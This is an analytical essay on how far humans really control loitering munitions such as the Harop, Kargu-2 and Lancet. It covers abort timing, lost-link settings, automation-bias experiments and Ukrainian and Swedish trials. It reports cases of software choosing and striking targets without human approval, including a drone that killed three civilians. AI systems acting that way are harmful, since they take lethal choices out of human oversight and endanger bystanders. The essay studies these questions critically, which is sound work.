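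IAI announced the **Maritime Harop** in September 2017 for vessels from patrol boats to frigates. It changed the launcher and the communication channel but kept the camera, the operator and the ability to abort an attack. Boaz Levi, an IAI executive, presented the weapon as an alternative to anti-ship missiles, and said it can also gather intelligence and lets the operator "choose the precise timing of the attack".

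That makes the Harop easier to supervise than a fire-and-forget missile. A crew could send one towards a suspicious ship, look at the ship's deck and flag, and then decide whether to attack. If the ship turned out to be a ferry, the Harop could keep circling, though the crew would eventually have to bring it down somewhere safe. Watts and Bode list an unnamed Asian country as a customer for the naval version, and the Netherlands has since announced that it will buy Harops for its navy's amphibious and support ships.

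### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016

The first reported use of a Harop in war was in April 2016, during four days of fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. On 4 April a video appeared online of what looked like a Harop above Armenian positions. Armenia's defence ministry reported that the drone had hit a bus taking volunteers from Armenia's Sisian region to the front, killing seven of them. One of the wounded died in hospital on 21 April, according to *Karabakh* (Garibov, 2016), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

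Azerbaijani sources said the Harop made six precise strikes during the fighting. Garibov notes that nobody had officially confirmed this, and lists the targets as a self-propelled gun, air defence units, an assembly point for soldiers and an airbase runway. SIPRI also reports six strikes, including the one on the bus. The strikes on the assembly point and the bus may be the same one.

SIPRI adds that Azerbaijan "reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode", citing an Azerbaijani defence website. This is weak evidence, because the website had an obvious interest in presenting the strikes as careful. Readers also cannot tell from this sentence what an operator saw or how long the operator took to decide.

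The targets are better evidence. Neither a bus nor a runway emits an air defence radar signal, so a radar seeker could not have led the Harop to them. If the reports of these targets are right, the munition must have found them by camera or by coordinates. A crew could have entered the runway's position before launch, but the bus was moving along the road to the front, so someone very likely chose it on video.

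It is harder to judge whether the operator chose well. A bus is ordinarily a civilian vehicle, and an operator watching from above could not easily tell whether the passengers were volunteers or villagers. The operator may have had a report that fighters were on their way from Sisian, or may have seen a large vehicle on a road near the front and assumed it carried fighters. The video and the deaths would have been the same in either case. Armenia said the passengers were volunteers bound for the battlefield, so the strike was not clearly a mistake, but this does not show that the operator knew who they were.

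### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020, and what strike footage can prove

Azerbaijan used Harops again in the much larger war of autumn 2020. Watts and Bode record that it used them to destroy Armenian air defence systems, and quote Hikmet Hajiyev, a foreign policy adviser to Azerbaijan's president, praising them as very effective. Egozi, in *The First Loitering Weapon Systems War*, identifies the Harop from video footage from the war zone.

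Hajiyev's praise is about results, so it does not show how Azerbaijani crews reached their decisions. The choice of target is also less informative than it was in 2016, because an air defence system includes radars. A strike on one would fit either description of the Harop, since an operator could have recognised a launcher on the screen or a radar seeker could have followed a signal.

Footage from the munition's own camera can help with part of this. The camera is a few feet from the warhead and does not survive the attack, so any pictures from the dive must have reached a receiver before the explosion. The munition therefore had a working video link for at least as long as the recording lasts. Film shot from outside the munition, whether from the ground or by another drone overhead, does not prove that it had such a link. The video of 4 April 2016 is of this kind.

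A working video link does not show that the operator chose the target carefully. A typical strike clip would begin after the choice has been made, with the target already in the centre of the picture. It would look the same whether the operator had studied the site for an hour or for five seconds. It would also look the same if software had picked the target and the operator had simply let the recording run, because video from a munition does not show whether the operator sent it any commands.

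Governments also choose which clips to publish, and they favour those that make good publicity, such as a direct hit on a missile launcher. They would not release video of an attack in which a farmer walked into view ten seconds before impact, or hours of video in which an operator looked at a farmhouse, was unsure and moved on. Those hours would be much better evidence of the operator's judgement than footage of a strike. A published clip can occasionally prove that an operator was careless, if it shows people near the target and the dive continues. But a clip with nobody in view does not prove that the operator was careful, because the camera shows very little of the surrounding area as the munition gets close.

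To assess an operator's judgement, an investigator would need the full recording from the moment the target came into view and a timestamped log of commands. It would also help to know what the operator had heard from other sources and how often crews in the same unit aborted attacks. Bode and Watts found that gaps in this kind of public data fundamentally limit what outsiders can establish about the quality of human control, and they asked states to release more, including how they train operators.

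### Syria, and India against Pakistan

Israel has also reportedly used the Harop in Syria, including to destroy a Russian-made Pantsir air defence vehicle in May 2018. The Dutch naval website Marineschepen reported that the Israeli navy used it to attack Syrian forces in December 2024. Because a Pantsir carries its own radar, the 2018 strike, like those of 2020, could fit either account of how the Harop finds its targets.

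The largest reported use came in May 2025, when India sent Harops and other Israeli-made drones against military sites in Pakistan, in or near cities including Lahore, Karachi and Rawalpindi. Pakistan's military identified the Harops and claimed to have shot down most of the drones. Pakistani security sources later said that 77 Indian drones of all types had been brought down. India's defence ministry said its forces had targeted air defence radars and systems.

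Neither government has explained how the operators chose or approved targets. The question is more pressing than it was on the hillsides of Nagorno-Karabakh because Lahore and Karachi are among the most crowded cities in the world. An operator can decline to attack but cannot control where a damaged Harop comes down, and a munition that falls short, or that defenders shoot down over a street, can kill people no operator selected.

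Radars are also the only targets for which the disputed seeker would matter. If India's Harops have only a camera, somebody had to find each radar on a screen, but if they also have a radar seeker, the munitions might have found the radars themselves. India also owns the Harpy, which can certainly find radars by itself, so even a confirmed strike on a radar would not show which weapon was used. Wreckage might settle part of the argument, because a Harop that came down with its nose intact would show whether there was a radar receiver behind the camera.

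## What an operator's approval is worth: time, information and the data link

A Harop operator has to approve each attack, and makers advertise the same rule for most other loitering munitions. How much this protects anyone depends on the conditions under which the operator decides. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person has enough time to deliberate. Someone watching a munition's video therefore needs a clear picture of the target, some knowledge of what is around it, time to think and permission to refuse. To withdraw an approval, the operator also needs a working radio link.

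### What the picture shows

A camera can show detail or surroundings, but rarely both at once. If a camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide is pointed at a truck two kilometres away, a ten-degree field of view covers about 350 metres, enough to include the houses on both sides of the road. Each pixel covers 27 centimetres, so a person is about two pixels wide. If the operator zooms in to one degree, each pixel covers less than three centimetres, and the operator can probably see whether the person is carrying something. But the picture is now only 35 metres across and no longer includes the houses. A careful operator would switch between the two views, which takes time.

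Neither view would show that an ambulance crew had arranged safe passage along that road. The operator has to hear that from somebody else before approving the attack. On the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts warn that operators may know too little about the situation to doubt a target the system suggests.

### A time budget for the abort

According to makers or other sources, most of the 24 munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue have an abort function. Bode and Watts describe it as a way to call off a strike if conditions change between detecting a target and authorising the attack. IAI says the Harop's operator can abort later than that, during the dive. An abort function that works only until authorisation adds little, since an operator who has not yet approved an attack can withhold approval.

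Whether an abort during the dive can succeed is mostly a matter of arithmetic:

**time left = time to impact − link delay − human reaction time**

The time to impact is measured from the moment something changes at the target, such as a child coming round a corner. The link delay is the time it takes for the video to reach the operator and the command to go back. The reaction time covers noticing the child, understanding the picture, deciding and pressing the button. The time to impact, minus the link delay and the reaction time, must be long enough for the munition to pull out of its dive.

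Suppose a dive lasts 12 seconds, the link delay totals one second, the operator takes 2.5 seconds to react and the munition needs 1.5 seconds to pull away. These times are illustrative. The munition's speed is the Harop's listed maximum of 417 kilometres an hour, or 116 metres a second.

| Child appears | Munition's distance from target | Time left when the command arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
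| 8 seconds before impact | 930 m | 4.5 seconds | The munition pulls away |
| 5 seconds before impact | 580 m | 1.5 seconds | It just pulls away |
| 4 seconds before impact | 460 m | 0.5 seconds | The command arrives too late to help |
| 3 seconds before impact | 350 m | −0.5 seconds | The munition has already exploded |

In this example the operator can do nothing about a child who appears in the last five seconds, although the video is still live and the button still works. If the link delay is two seconds and the operator needs five seconds to react because of a second screen, the limit moves to eight and a half seconds before impact, almost a kilometre from the target. The operator can then respond only to what appears in the first three and a half seconds of the dive.

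A maker can truthfully advertise an abort "seconds before striking" even though this gap exists. For an abort command to arrive three seconds before impact, the child must appear six and a half seconds before impact.

Two and a half seconds is also a short time to interpret a picture. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In practice rounds, with clear images, a guide to the shapes and no time limit, the cadets still got 23 percent wrong.

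### The case for loitering

Artillery does much worse by the same measure. A shell fired at coordinates 20 kilometres away might be in the air for a minute, and nobody can call it back, so the gunners' last chance to intervene is a minute before impact, compared with five or eight and a half seconds for the munition in the example. A missile fired at coordinates without a data link can't be called back either. Before the dive starts, a loitering munition's operator may also be able to watch the target for many minutes, from several sides, and wait for a bus to leave.

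Supporters of loitering munitions argue on these grounds that operators can tell combatants from civilians better than the crews of mortars, rockets and small missiles can. Bode and Watts reply that loitering munitions bring "more generalized decision-making in targeting" and uncertainty about where a strike will land. This is a good argument against the Harpy but a much weaker one against the Harop, whose operator can look at a particular target before choosing it.

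A better objection is that crews may not get to use the extra time. Adya Madhavan of India's Takshashila Institution points out in *Loitering munitions: A gamble in the sky* (2025) that air defences may destroy a Harop if its operator does not decide quickly after finding a target. Small munitions also cannot loiter for long. The Israeli Spike Firefly can loiter for 15 minutes, or for 30 if its crew replaces the warhead with a second battery, which leaves it able to observe but not attack.

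The comparison with artillery also assumes that commanders would use both weapons in the same places. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 catalogued munitions for populated areas, according to Bode and Watts. If a commander would allow a loitering munition on a crowded street but never artillery fire, the munition could kill more civilians there, even though its operator has live video and may judge each strike better than a gunner would.

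### When the link fails

Hills, as well as enemies, can break a data link. The Switchblade and the Turkish Kargu-2 use line-of-sight links, which are most at risk at the end of the dive, when the munition is low. Suppose, again for illustration, that the crew is ten kilometres from the target, with a 200-metre ridge in between, two kilometres short of the target. A munition diving at 45 degrees at the speed used above would drop behind the ridge and lose the link about three seconds before impact. For the operator to stop the attack in the earlier example, the child would then have to appear at least six and a half seconds before impact, instead of five.

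What the munition does next depends on a setting that its designer or crew chose before launch. There are five main possibilities.

| Setting | If the link fails during the search | If the link fails during the dive |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It keeps to its programmed route or search | It carries on to impact |
| Circle | It waits for the link until its fuel runs low | It climbs away and waits |
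| Return | It flies back to where the link worked, or lands if it can | It climbs away and flies back |
| Self-destruct | It destroys itself, ideally over empty ground | It explodes early, and fragments may hit people nearby |
| Complete the attack | It attacks a target the operator has already designated, if there is one | It hits the approved target, whatever has changed since |

A broken data link counts as a refusal if the munition then circles, returns or destroys itself, and as consent if it completes the attack. Of two crews with identical munitions, video and abort buttons, one could lose control at the moment of approval while the other keeps it until shortly before impact.

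There is a reasonable case for completing the attack. A person approved the target a few seconds ago, and an artillery crew could not have recalled a shell either. A munition that aborts whenever the link is interrupted wastes money and may leave soldiers under fire. Wahid Nawabi, the chief executive of the Switchblade's maker, has said that greater autonomy will make electronic countermeasures less effective against the company's munitions. A break in the last one and a half seconds of the example dive would make no difference, because any command arriving then would be too late to help.

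The case is much weaker if the link fails before the dive. Suppose an operator has marked a truck as the target and is waiting for a bus to get clear. If the software treats a marked target as an approved one, losing the link could start the attack the operator was holding back. A designer can prevent this by requiring a separate command to attack and making the munition circle if the command never comes.

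Software that is allowed to choose a new target after losing the link removes even more control. No operator can approve or veto the new target, even if one approved every attack while the link worked. An advertised abort function is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how the munition is set to respond to a lost link, and an engineer who never saw the target may have chosen that setting.

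### One operator, several munitions

The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in coordinated attacks. STM has described tests meant to let its Kargu-2 fly in swarms of up to 20.

An operator who cycles through ten video feeds, looking at each for four seconds, returns to the same feed every 40 seconds, so a 12-second dive can begin and end between looks. The operator could watch every dive by sending the munitions down one at a time, but this would take two minutes and give up much of the advantage of having ten. If all ten dive together, the operator may have approved all ten targets but can properly watch only one.

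A similar worry applies to combat aircraft. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpits, describes software that quickly gives a pilot a list of targets. One might be a mislabelled civilian aircraft, and the pilot might miss the error in the rush.

DiNapoli thinks a person can control a swarm without supervising each drone. If reports show that some drones have acted against the operator's intentions, he or she can correct the swarm, much as someone who smells burning popcorn can stop the microwave without having controlled individual kernels. DiNapoli also compares the operator to a conductor, who doesn't need to play every instrument.

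This kind of control can stop a mistake from spreading, but by the time an operator learns of a wrong strike, people may be dead. DiNapoli's other argument, that people can exercise control when they design and test a system, is more useful here. A designer could let only one munition dive at a time, or block approval until the operator has opened that munition's video. The Harop already works somewhat like this, since its operator directs one munition while the others wait.

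### Disagreeing with the software

Software that labels targets can save an operator time, but the operator may rely too heavily on its recommendations, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments on military decisions have found very different amounts of this bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online carried out a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

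When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. In those trials their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. They could study the returning image for as long as they liked, but it no longer held the information they needed. Extra time is of little use to an operator who cannot check the label. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and the participants were not trained operators.

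Kahn and colleagues found much less automation bias in a task that people could check themselves. They compared 236 West Point cadets surveyed in 2025 with 702 members of the public surveyed in nine countries in 2022, who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could revise the answer. In the easier half of the rounds, a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

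In these easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Judging by the trial counts, these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched in 8.3 percent of rounds and the public in 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

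The paper suggests that the difference may come from military training, but the experiment cannot show this, and the cadets were not under fire. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they were told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

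People can also trust software too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In their experiment, they report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change.

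Experts seem to resist bad advice better when the task matches their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. Many participants in the remaining studies were online workers with little reason to be careful. Munition operators are usually trained and have a great deal at stake, so the higher figures from Holbrook and colleagues may not apply to them.

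Trained operators still have to work fast. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed an automated face-matching system most often when they had the least time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but the system made few errors, so an increase would have been hard to detect.

More reliable software can worsen automation bias, because an operator who has seen many correct labels has little reason to study the next one. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

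Screen design can help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which people used automated advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but not when it only displayed its confidence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation. A munition's screen could hide the words "military vehicle" until the operator had looked at the truck and typed in what it was. That would take a few seconds, which an operator usually has while the munition is circling but not during the dive.

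### Permission to refuse

An operator who spots a mistake must also be free to act on it. A formal right to refuse may not be enough, because soldiers train to follow orders and advice from the people around them. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets felt less responsible for their own action than civilians did when they disobeyed an order, even to prevent harm. The study measured this feeling indirectly, and feeling less responsible does not mean that cadets would refuse less often.

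Advice can also change how people weigh lives. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 percent changed their answer, and the robot had almost exactly the same effect as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked again.

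Commanders also influence refusals through the procedures they write. An operator who must justify refusals in writing, but not approvals, will probably approve more strikes. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could also require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who then approves a wrong target may be obeying the procedure rather than showing automation bias.

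## Munitions that recognise targets by camera

Image-recognition software can partly or fully replace a munition's operator in looking for targets. It may only draw a box around a possible tank, or it may steer the munition into the tank without human approval. Both kinds of software can run on the same small computer, so neither the hardware nor an "AI" label in a brochure shows which decisions the operator still makes.

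### How software recognises a vehicle

People label the objects in thousands of pictures as tanks, lorries or missile launchers. A training program then adjusts a neural network, a large set of numerical weights, until its output mostly agrees with the labels. In flight, the network processes each camera frame. For every object it detects, it returns a class, a box around the object and a confidence score between zero and one.

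The network's weights serve as its target profile. Nobody can tell from millions of weights what the network treats as a tank, whereas an engineer can read the Harpy's stored list of radar signals. Testers therefore have to show the network more pictures and count its mistakes, but good pictures of an enemy's launchers in snow or fog are scarce. The Swedish software company Scaleout and its partner AI Verse are making artificial ones, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

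Someone also has to choose how high the confidence score must be before the software reports or attacks a target. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 excludes most of the tractors mistaken for tanks, but the software then misses more camouflaged tanks. The score is also an unreliable measure of probability, because a network can give a wrong identification a high score in conditions its training pictures did not cover.

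### Suggesting, following and attacking

| What the software does | What a person still decides | Last point of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a target | Whether the label is right, and whether to attack | During the dive, while the data link holds |
| Follows a chosen target to impact | Which object to attack, and when | During the dive, or at lock-on if the link then fails |
| Finds and attacks a target by itself | The area, the kinds of target and the time of launch | Launch, unless someone is watching over a working link |

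When software suggests targets, the operator checks them. *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, from Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), gives two reasons for keeping that check when drone swarms scout for ground troops. A warm patch of ground may register as a person or a vehicle, and operators are so far better than machines at telling civilians from enemies.

One approval can cover several attacks. In Forces News' *AI powered swarms pick their own targets mark future drone warfare*, the drone specialist David Hambling describes a commander who looks at what the scouting drones have found and picks the valid targets. The attack drones then divide those targets among themselves. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter killer drone* reports that British companies tested a swarm of eight drones in Wales, which received an operator's permission before a simulated attack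 on an armoured column. The need for permission matters less than whether the operator had looked at each vehicle or only at the column.

Following a target is simpler for software than recognising one. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers the munition towards it. The software may not need to recognise the object, since a basic tracker can follow a patch of pixels from one frame to the next. The operator has already decided what to hit, as with the Harop.

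The software has more to decide if the operator marks a place instead of an object. In a US live-fire test, one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the strikes, and the drones then flew to three separate targets and hit them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The operator chose the target if the objective was a particular vehicle, but if it was a clearing where a vehicle was expected, the software had to select which object there to attack.

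### Libya, 2020: what the UN panel reported

The best-known claim that a camera-guided munition attacked people by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. In March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, which had Turkish support, was driving the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the retreat in a passage that the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

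Many news outlets presented this as a first. The headline of the Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* said the drones may have done so "without being instructed to". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was more careful about casualties, saying it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, though the panel implied it probably had.

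The panel's wording does not fully support the headlines. It mentions the Kargu-2 and larger, remotely flown drones as alternatives, joined by "or", so it does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd description of an attack with no operator. Even if the munition could attack without a data link, it may have had one, and someone may have been watching the video and choosing the target.

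The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The ICRC casebook shows that the panel reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but from the remotely flown drones and the autonomous systems together. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) also notes that the panel did not specify whether anyone had died.

STM's own publicity made the claim plausible. According to The Independent, the company said the Kargu used machine learning to classify objects, which allowed it to "select and engage targets". KPBS (2021) reported that crews could operate it autonomously or manually. After the panel's report became news, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

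STM's advertisement and its chief executive's denial may both be accurate. "Select" in the advertisement could mean that the software picks an object out of the picture and follows it after an operator approves. But STM had a reason to advertise autonomy before the report and to deny it afterwards. Güleryüz was also describing how the product is meant to work, which does not show what a crew near Tripoli did with it.

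Analysts disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unconventional weapons, wrote in a passage quoted by Axios that if the panel was right, it would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". In Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, he said that the use of AI might be new, but autonomous weapons were not. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought the panel's label was new, because armies had been using loitering munitions for years. Legal scholars at West Point used the phrase "possible use" in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*.

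The evidence supports little more than "possible use" of the autonomous mode against people. The passage is reasonable evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that the panel believed they had such a mode, but it does not show that a crew used it this way.

### The Lancet

The Lancet raises the same difficulty, though far more footage of it exists. ZALA Aero, part of Russia's Kalashnikov group, unveiled this loitering munition in 2019 and advertised that it could autonomously find and hit an assigned target. An "assigned target" could mean one howitzer that a person has picked out, which the software only has to follow, or any howitzer in the area, in which case the software would choose.

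In a typical attack in Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone finds a gun or an air defence vehicle and a crew launches a Lancet towards it. Its operator steers by video, finds the target on the screen and sends the munition into its dive, while the reconnaissance drone films the result. Two people may therefore have looked at the target from two angles, which is a more thorough check than is possible with many munitions.

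Some videos of Lancet strikes from 2023 show a box around the target vehicle during the approach. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that year that Lancets contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to image recognition. Lancet software can therefore probably follow a vehicle and perhaps classify it. But, as with the Harop's footage, the box does not show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle.

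An operator steering by hand has good reason to want a target lock, because the link is most likely to fail late in the dive and a delayed picture makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. The evidence is consistent with people usually aiming the Lancet and software sometimes guiding it at the end. It does not rule out attacks in which the software chose the target.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian units rely heavily on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from a camera in the nose. Many carry explosives and destroy themselves in the attack. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone most of the way and marks a vehicle on the screen, then software steers the last stretch. During that stretch, the drone can still hit the vehicle if jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

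When a drone can finish its attack by camera after losing its link, the pilot has less chance to intervene. Suppose a drone is travelling at 25 metres a second when the pilot locks on to a lorry 500 metres away, and the link fails immediately. The drone will hit the lorry 20 seconds later, even if someone has walked up to it in the meantime. A pilot who waits until the drone is 100 metres away gives up only four seconds of control, but is more likely to lose the link before locking on.

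Such guidance has spread quickly. Auterion, a maker of drone software, was shipping more than 33,000 of its Skynode guidance computers to Ukraine in September 2025, according to DroneLife (2025). The Pentagon paid for them under a $50 million contract, or about $1,500 each. Auterion said all of them could receive Nemyx, a software upgrade that makes separate drones act as a coordinated swarm. An update could therefore change how autonomous these drones are without changing their hardware.

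People choose the targets for most Ukrainian systems. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI that recognises and tracks targets and navigates the "last mile". CSIS found that such systems "typically do not perform the entire process" of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own.

In its "Spider Web" raid of 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones against targets deep inside Russia, and it seems to have prepared software in case they lost their links. According to CSIS, as reported in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025), AI was probably critical in training the drones' software to spot threats, indicate where to strike each target and guide the drones there if the connection failed. This account does not establish how many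 drones lost contact with their pilots and finished the attack alone.

People can also choose the target and leave the timing to software. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, describes small Ukrainian swarms that use software from the company Swarmer to decide among themselves which drone attacks first and when. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times. Control over the target is less useful if the swarm may wait, because a house that held only soldiers when the officer chose it may also hold a family by the time the second drone arrives.

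### What the hit rates count

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent, so that one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures are consistent with each other. If each drone has an independent 15 percent chance of hitting, eight drones have a 73 percent chance of at least one hit, about the same as one drone with autonomous navigation.

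Shield AI, an American company, claims a similar rate. Its president, Ryan Tseng, told Aviation Week in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using the company's Hivemind software strike targets "at a rate of 75% or higher" in real conflicts. The figure comes from the seller and is hard to interpret without knowing which munitions it covers.

Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions. Thirty crash or get lost before finding anything, and 56 of the other 70 hit what they were aiming at. Eight of those 56 hit decoys or burned-out wrecks. The unit could truthfully report a hit rate of 56 percent of launches or 80 percent of attacks, although only 48 munitions hit a real, working target. None of these figures measures how many bystanders the munitions killed.

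Hit rates are also weak evidence of how well a munition recognises targets. A drone that follows the vehicle its pilot marked can hit every time without being able to tell a tank from a bus. For software that chooses targets, how often it attacks the wrong thing matters more, and neither CSIS's figure nor Shield AI's measures that.

### Choosing targets in Ukraine without an operator

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that his country has gone beyond terminal guidance at least once. He described a test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and struck targets with no human input in the final decision (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal calls it a one-off and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy builds drones and wants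 those rules changed, so his account needs independent confirmation.

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's military technology programme, tested drones that could detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously, and systems from six of seven companies passed, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). That figure counts the companies that passed and does not show how often their drones hit targets. The tests do not necessarily conflict with Ukraine's rules, because a drone that can find and strike a target by itself can also wait for a person to approve the strike.

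The most detailed claim about Russia concerns an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone flying towards a petrol station hit a wall and three civilians died. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which draws on the same newspaper, reports that the drone was meant to recognise propane tanks but missed them. The investigators found a Jetson Orin, a newer relative of the computer in the Lancet, but no antenna. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable.

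This is better evidence than anything the UN panel published about the Kargu-2, because the investigators had the software itself. The Jetson computer is weak evidence, since it could also have been used for ordinary terminal guidance. The missing antenna suggests that nobody could have sent an abort command, though an explosion can also destroy an antenna. The code is the most useful evidence because it can show which objects the drone was programmed to look for, but independent experts need to be able to examine it, since Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in the conclusion.

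Even if the investigators are right, it is unclear how much the software chose. Someone in Russia's forces apparently sent the drone to that petrol station. If the software only picked which tank to hit there, a person had chosen the site, much as a crew launching a cruise missile does. If the drone was set to search the city for propane tanks, the software chose the site as well, making the attack far closer to a Harpy mission. In either case, nobody could respond to the three people sheltering nearby.

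### The Swedish trial of January 2026

More is publicly known about software that chose a target from pictures in a Swedish trial, because Scaleout, the company that wrote it, has explained how it works. Scaleout ran the trial at a test range in Karlskoga during a three-day winter demonstration by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechRadar article, reports that about 20 start-ups and technology companies took part. The headline of the original article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map".

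"NATO-backed" describes the company and does not mean that NATO ran the trial. NATO's technology accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for an aerial reconnaissance project, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

Before the mission, people drew the area on a map, defined the mission and set its limits. They had also trained the recognition software and decided which kinds of vehicle it should look for. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Criteria that people can adjust for each mission determined the order of priority. Finally, someone pressed a button to start.

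**What the software decided.** The drone took off in fog at −18 °C with a Jetson Orin Nano on board. The software looked for vehicles in each frame and estimated where they were from how large they appeared:

**distance = focal length × real length ÷ length in the picture**

The software calculates a vehicle's distance from its length in the image and its real length, which the software takes from the class it has assigned. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a seven-metre vehicle that appears 70 pixels long is 100 metres away. If the software misclassifies that vehicle as a ten-metre launcher, it will calculate a distance of 143 metres, so a wrong label also produces a wrong position. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent for single frames. By averaging many frames and giving confident detections more weight, the software located the target to within one or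 two metres of its true position.

The software then scored every vehicle it had detected and chose the one with the highest score. Scaleout does not publish the formula, but a simple version would multiply a vehicle's priority by the software's confidence that it had identified the vehicle correctly. Suppose people have given launchers a priority of ten and radar vehicles a priority of eight. A radar vehicle identified with 0.9 confidence scores 7.2 and beats a launcher at 0.6, which scores 6. If the drone flies closer and its confidence in the launcher rises to 0.8, the launcher scores 8 and becomes the target. In this example, people set the priorities, but none of them chose the launcher or knew that the software had changed targets.

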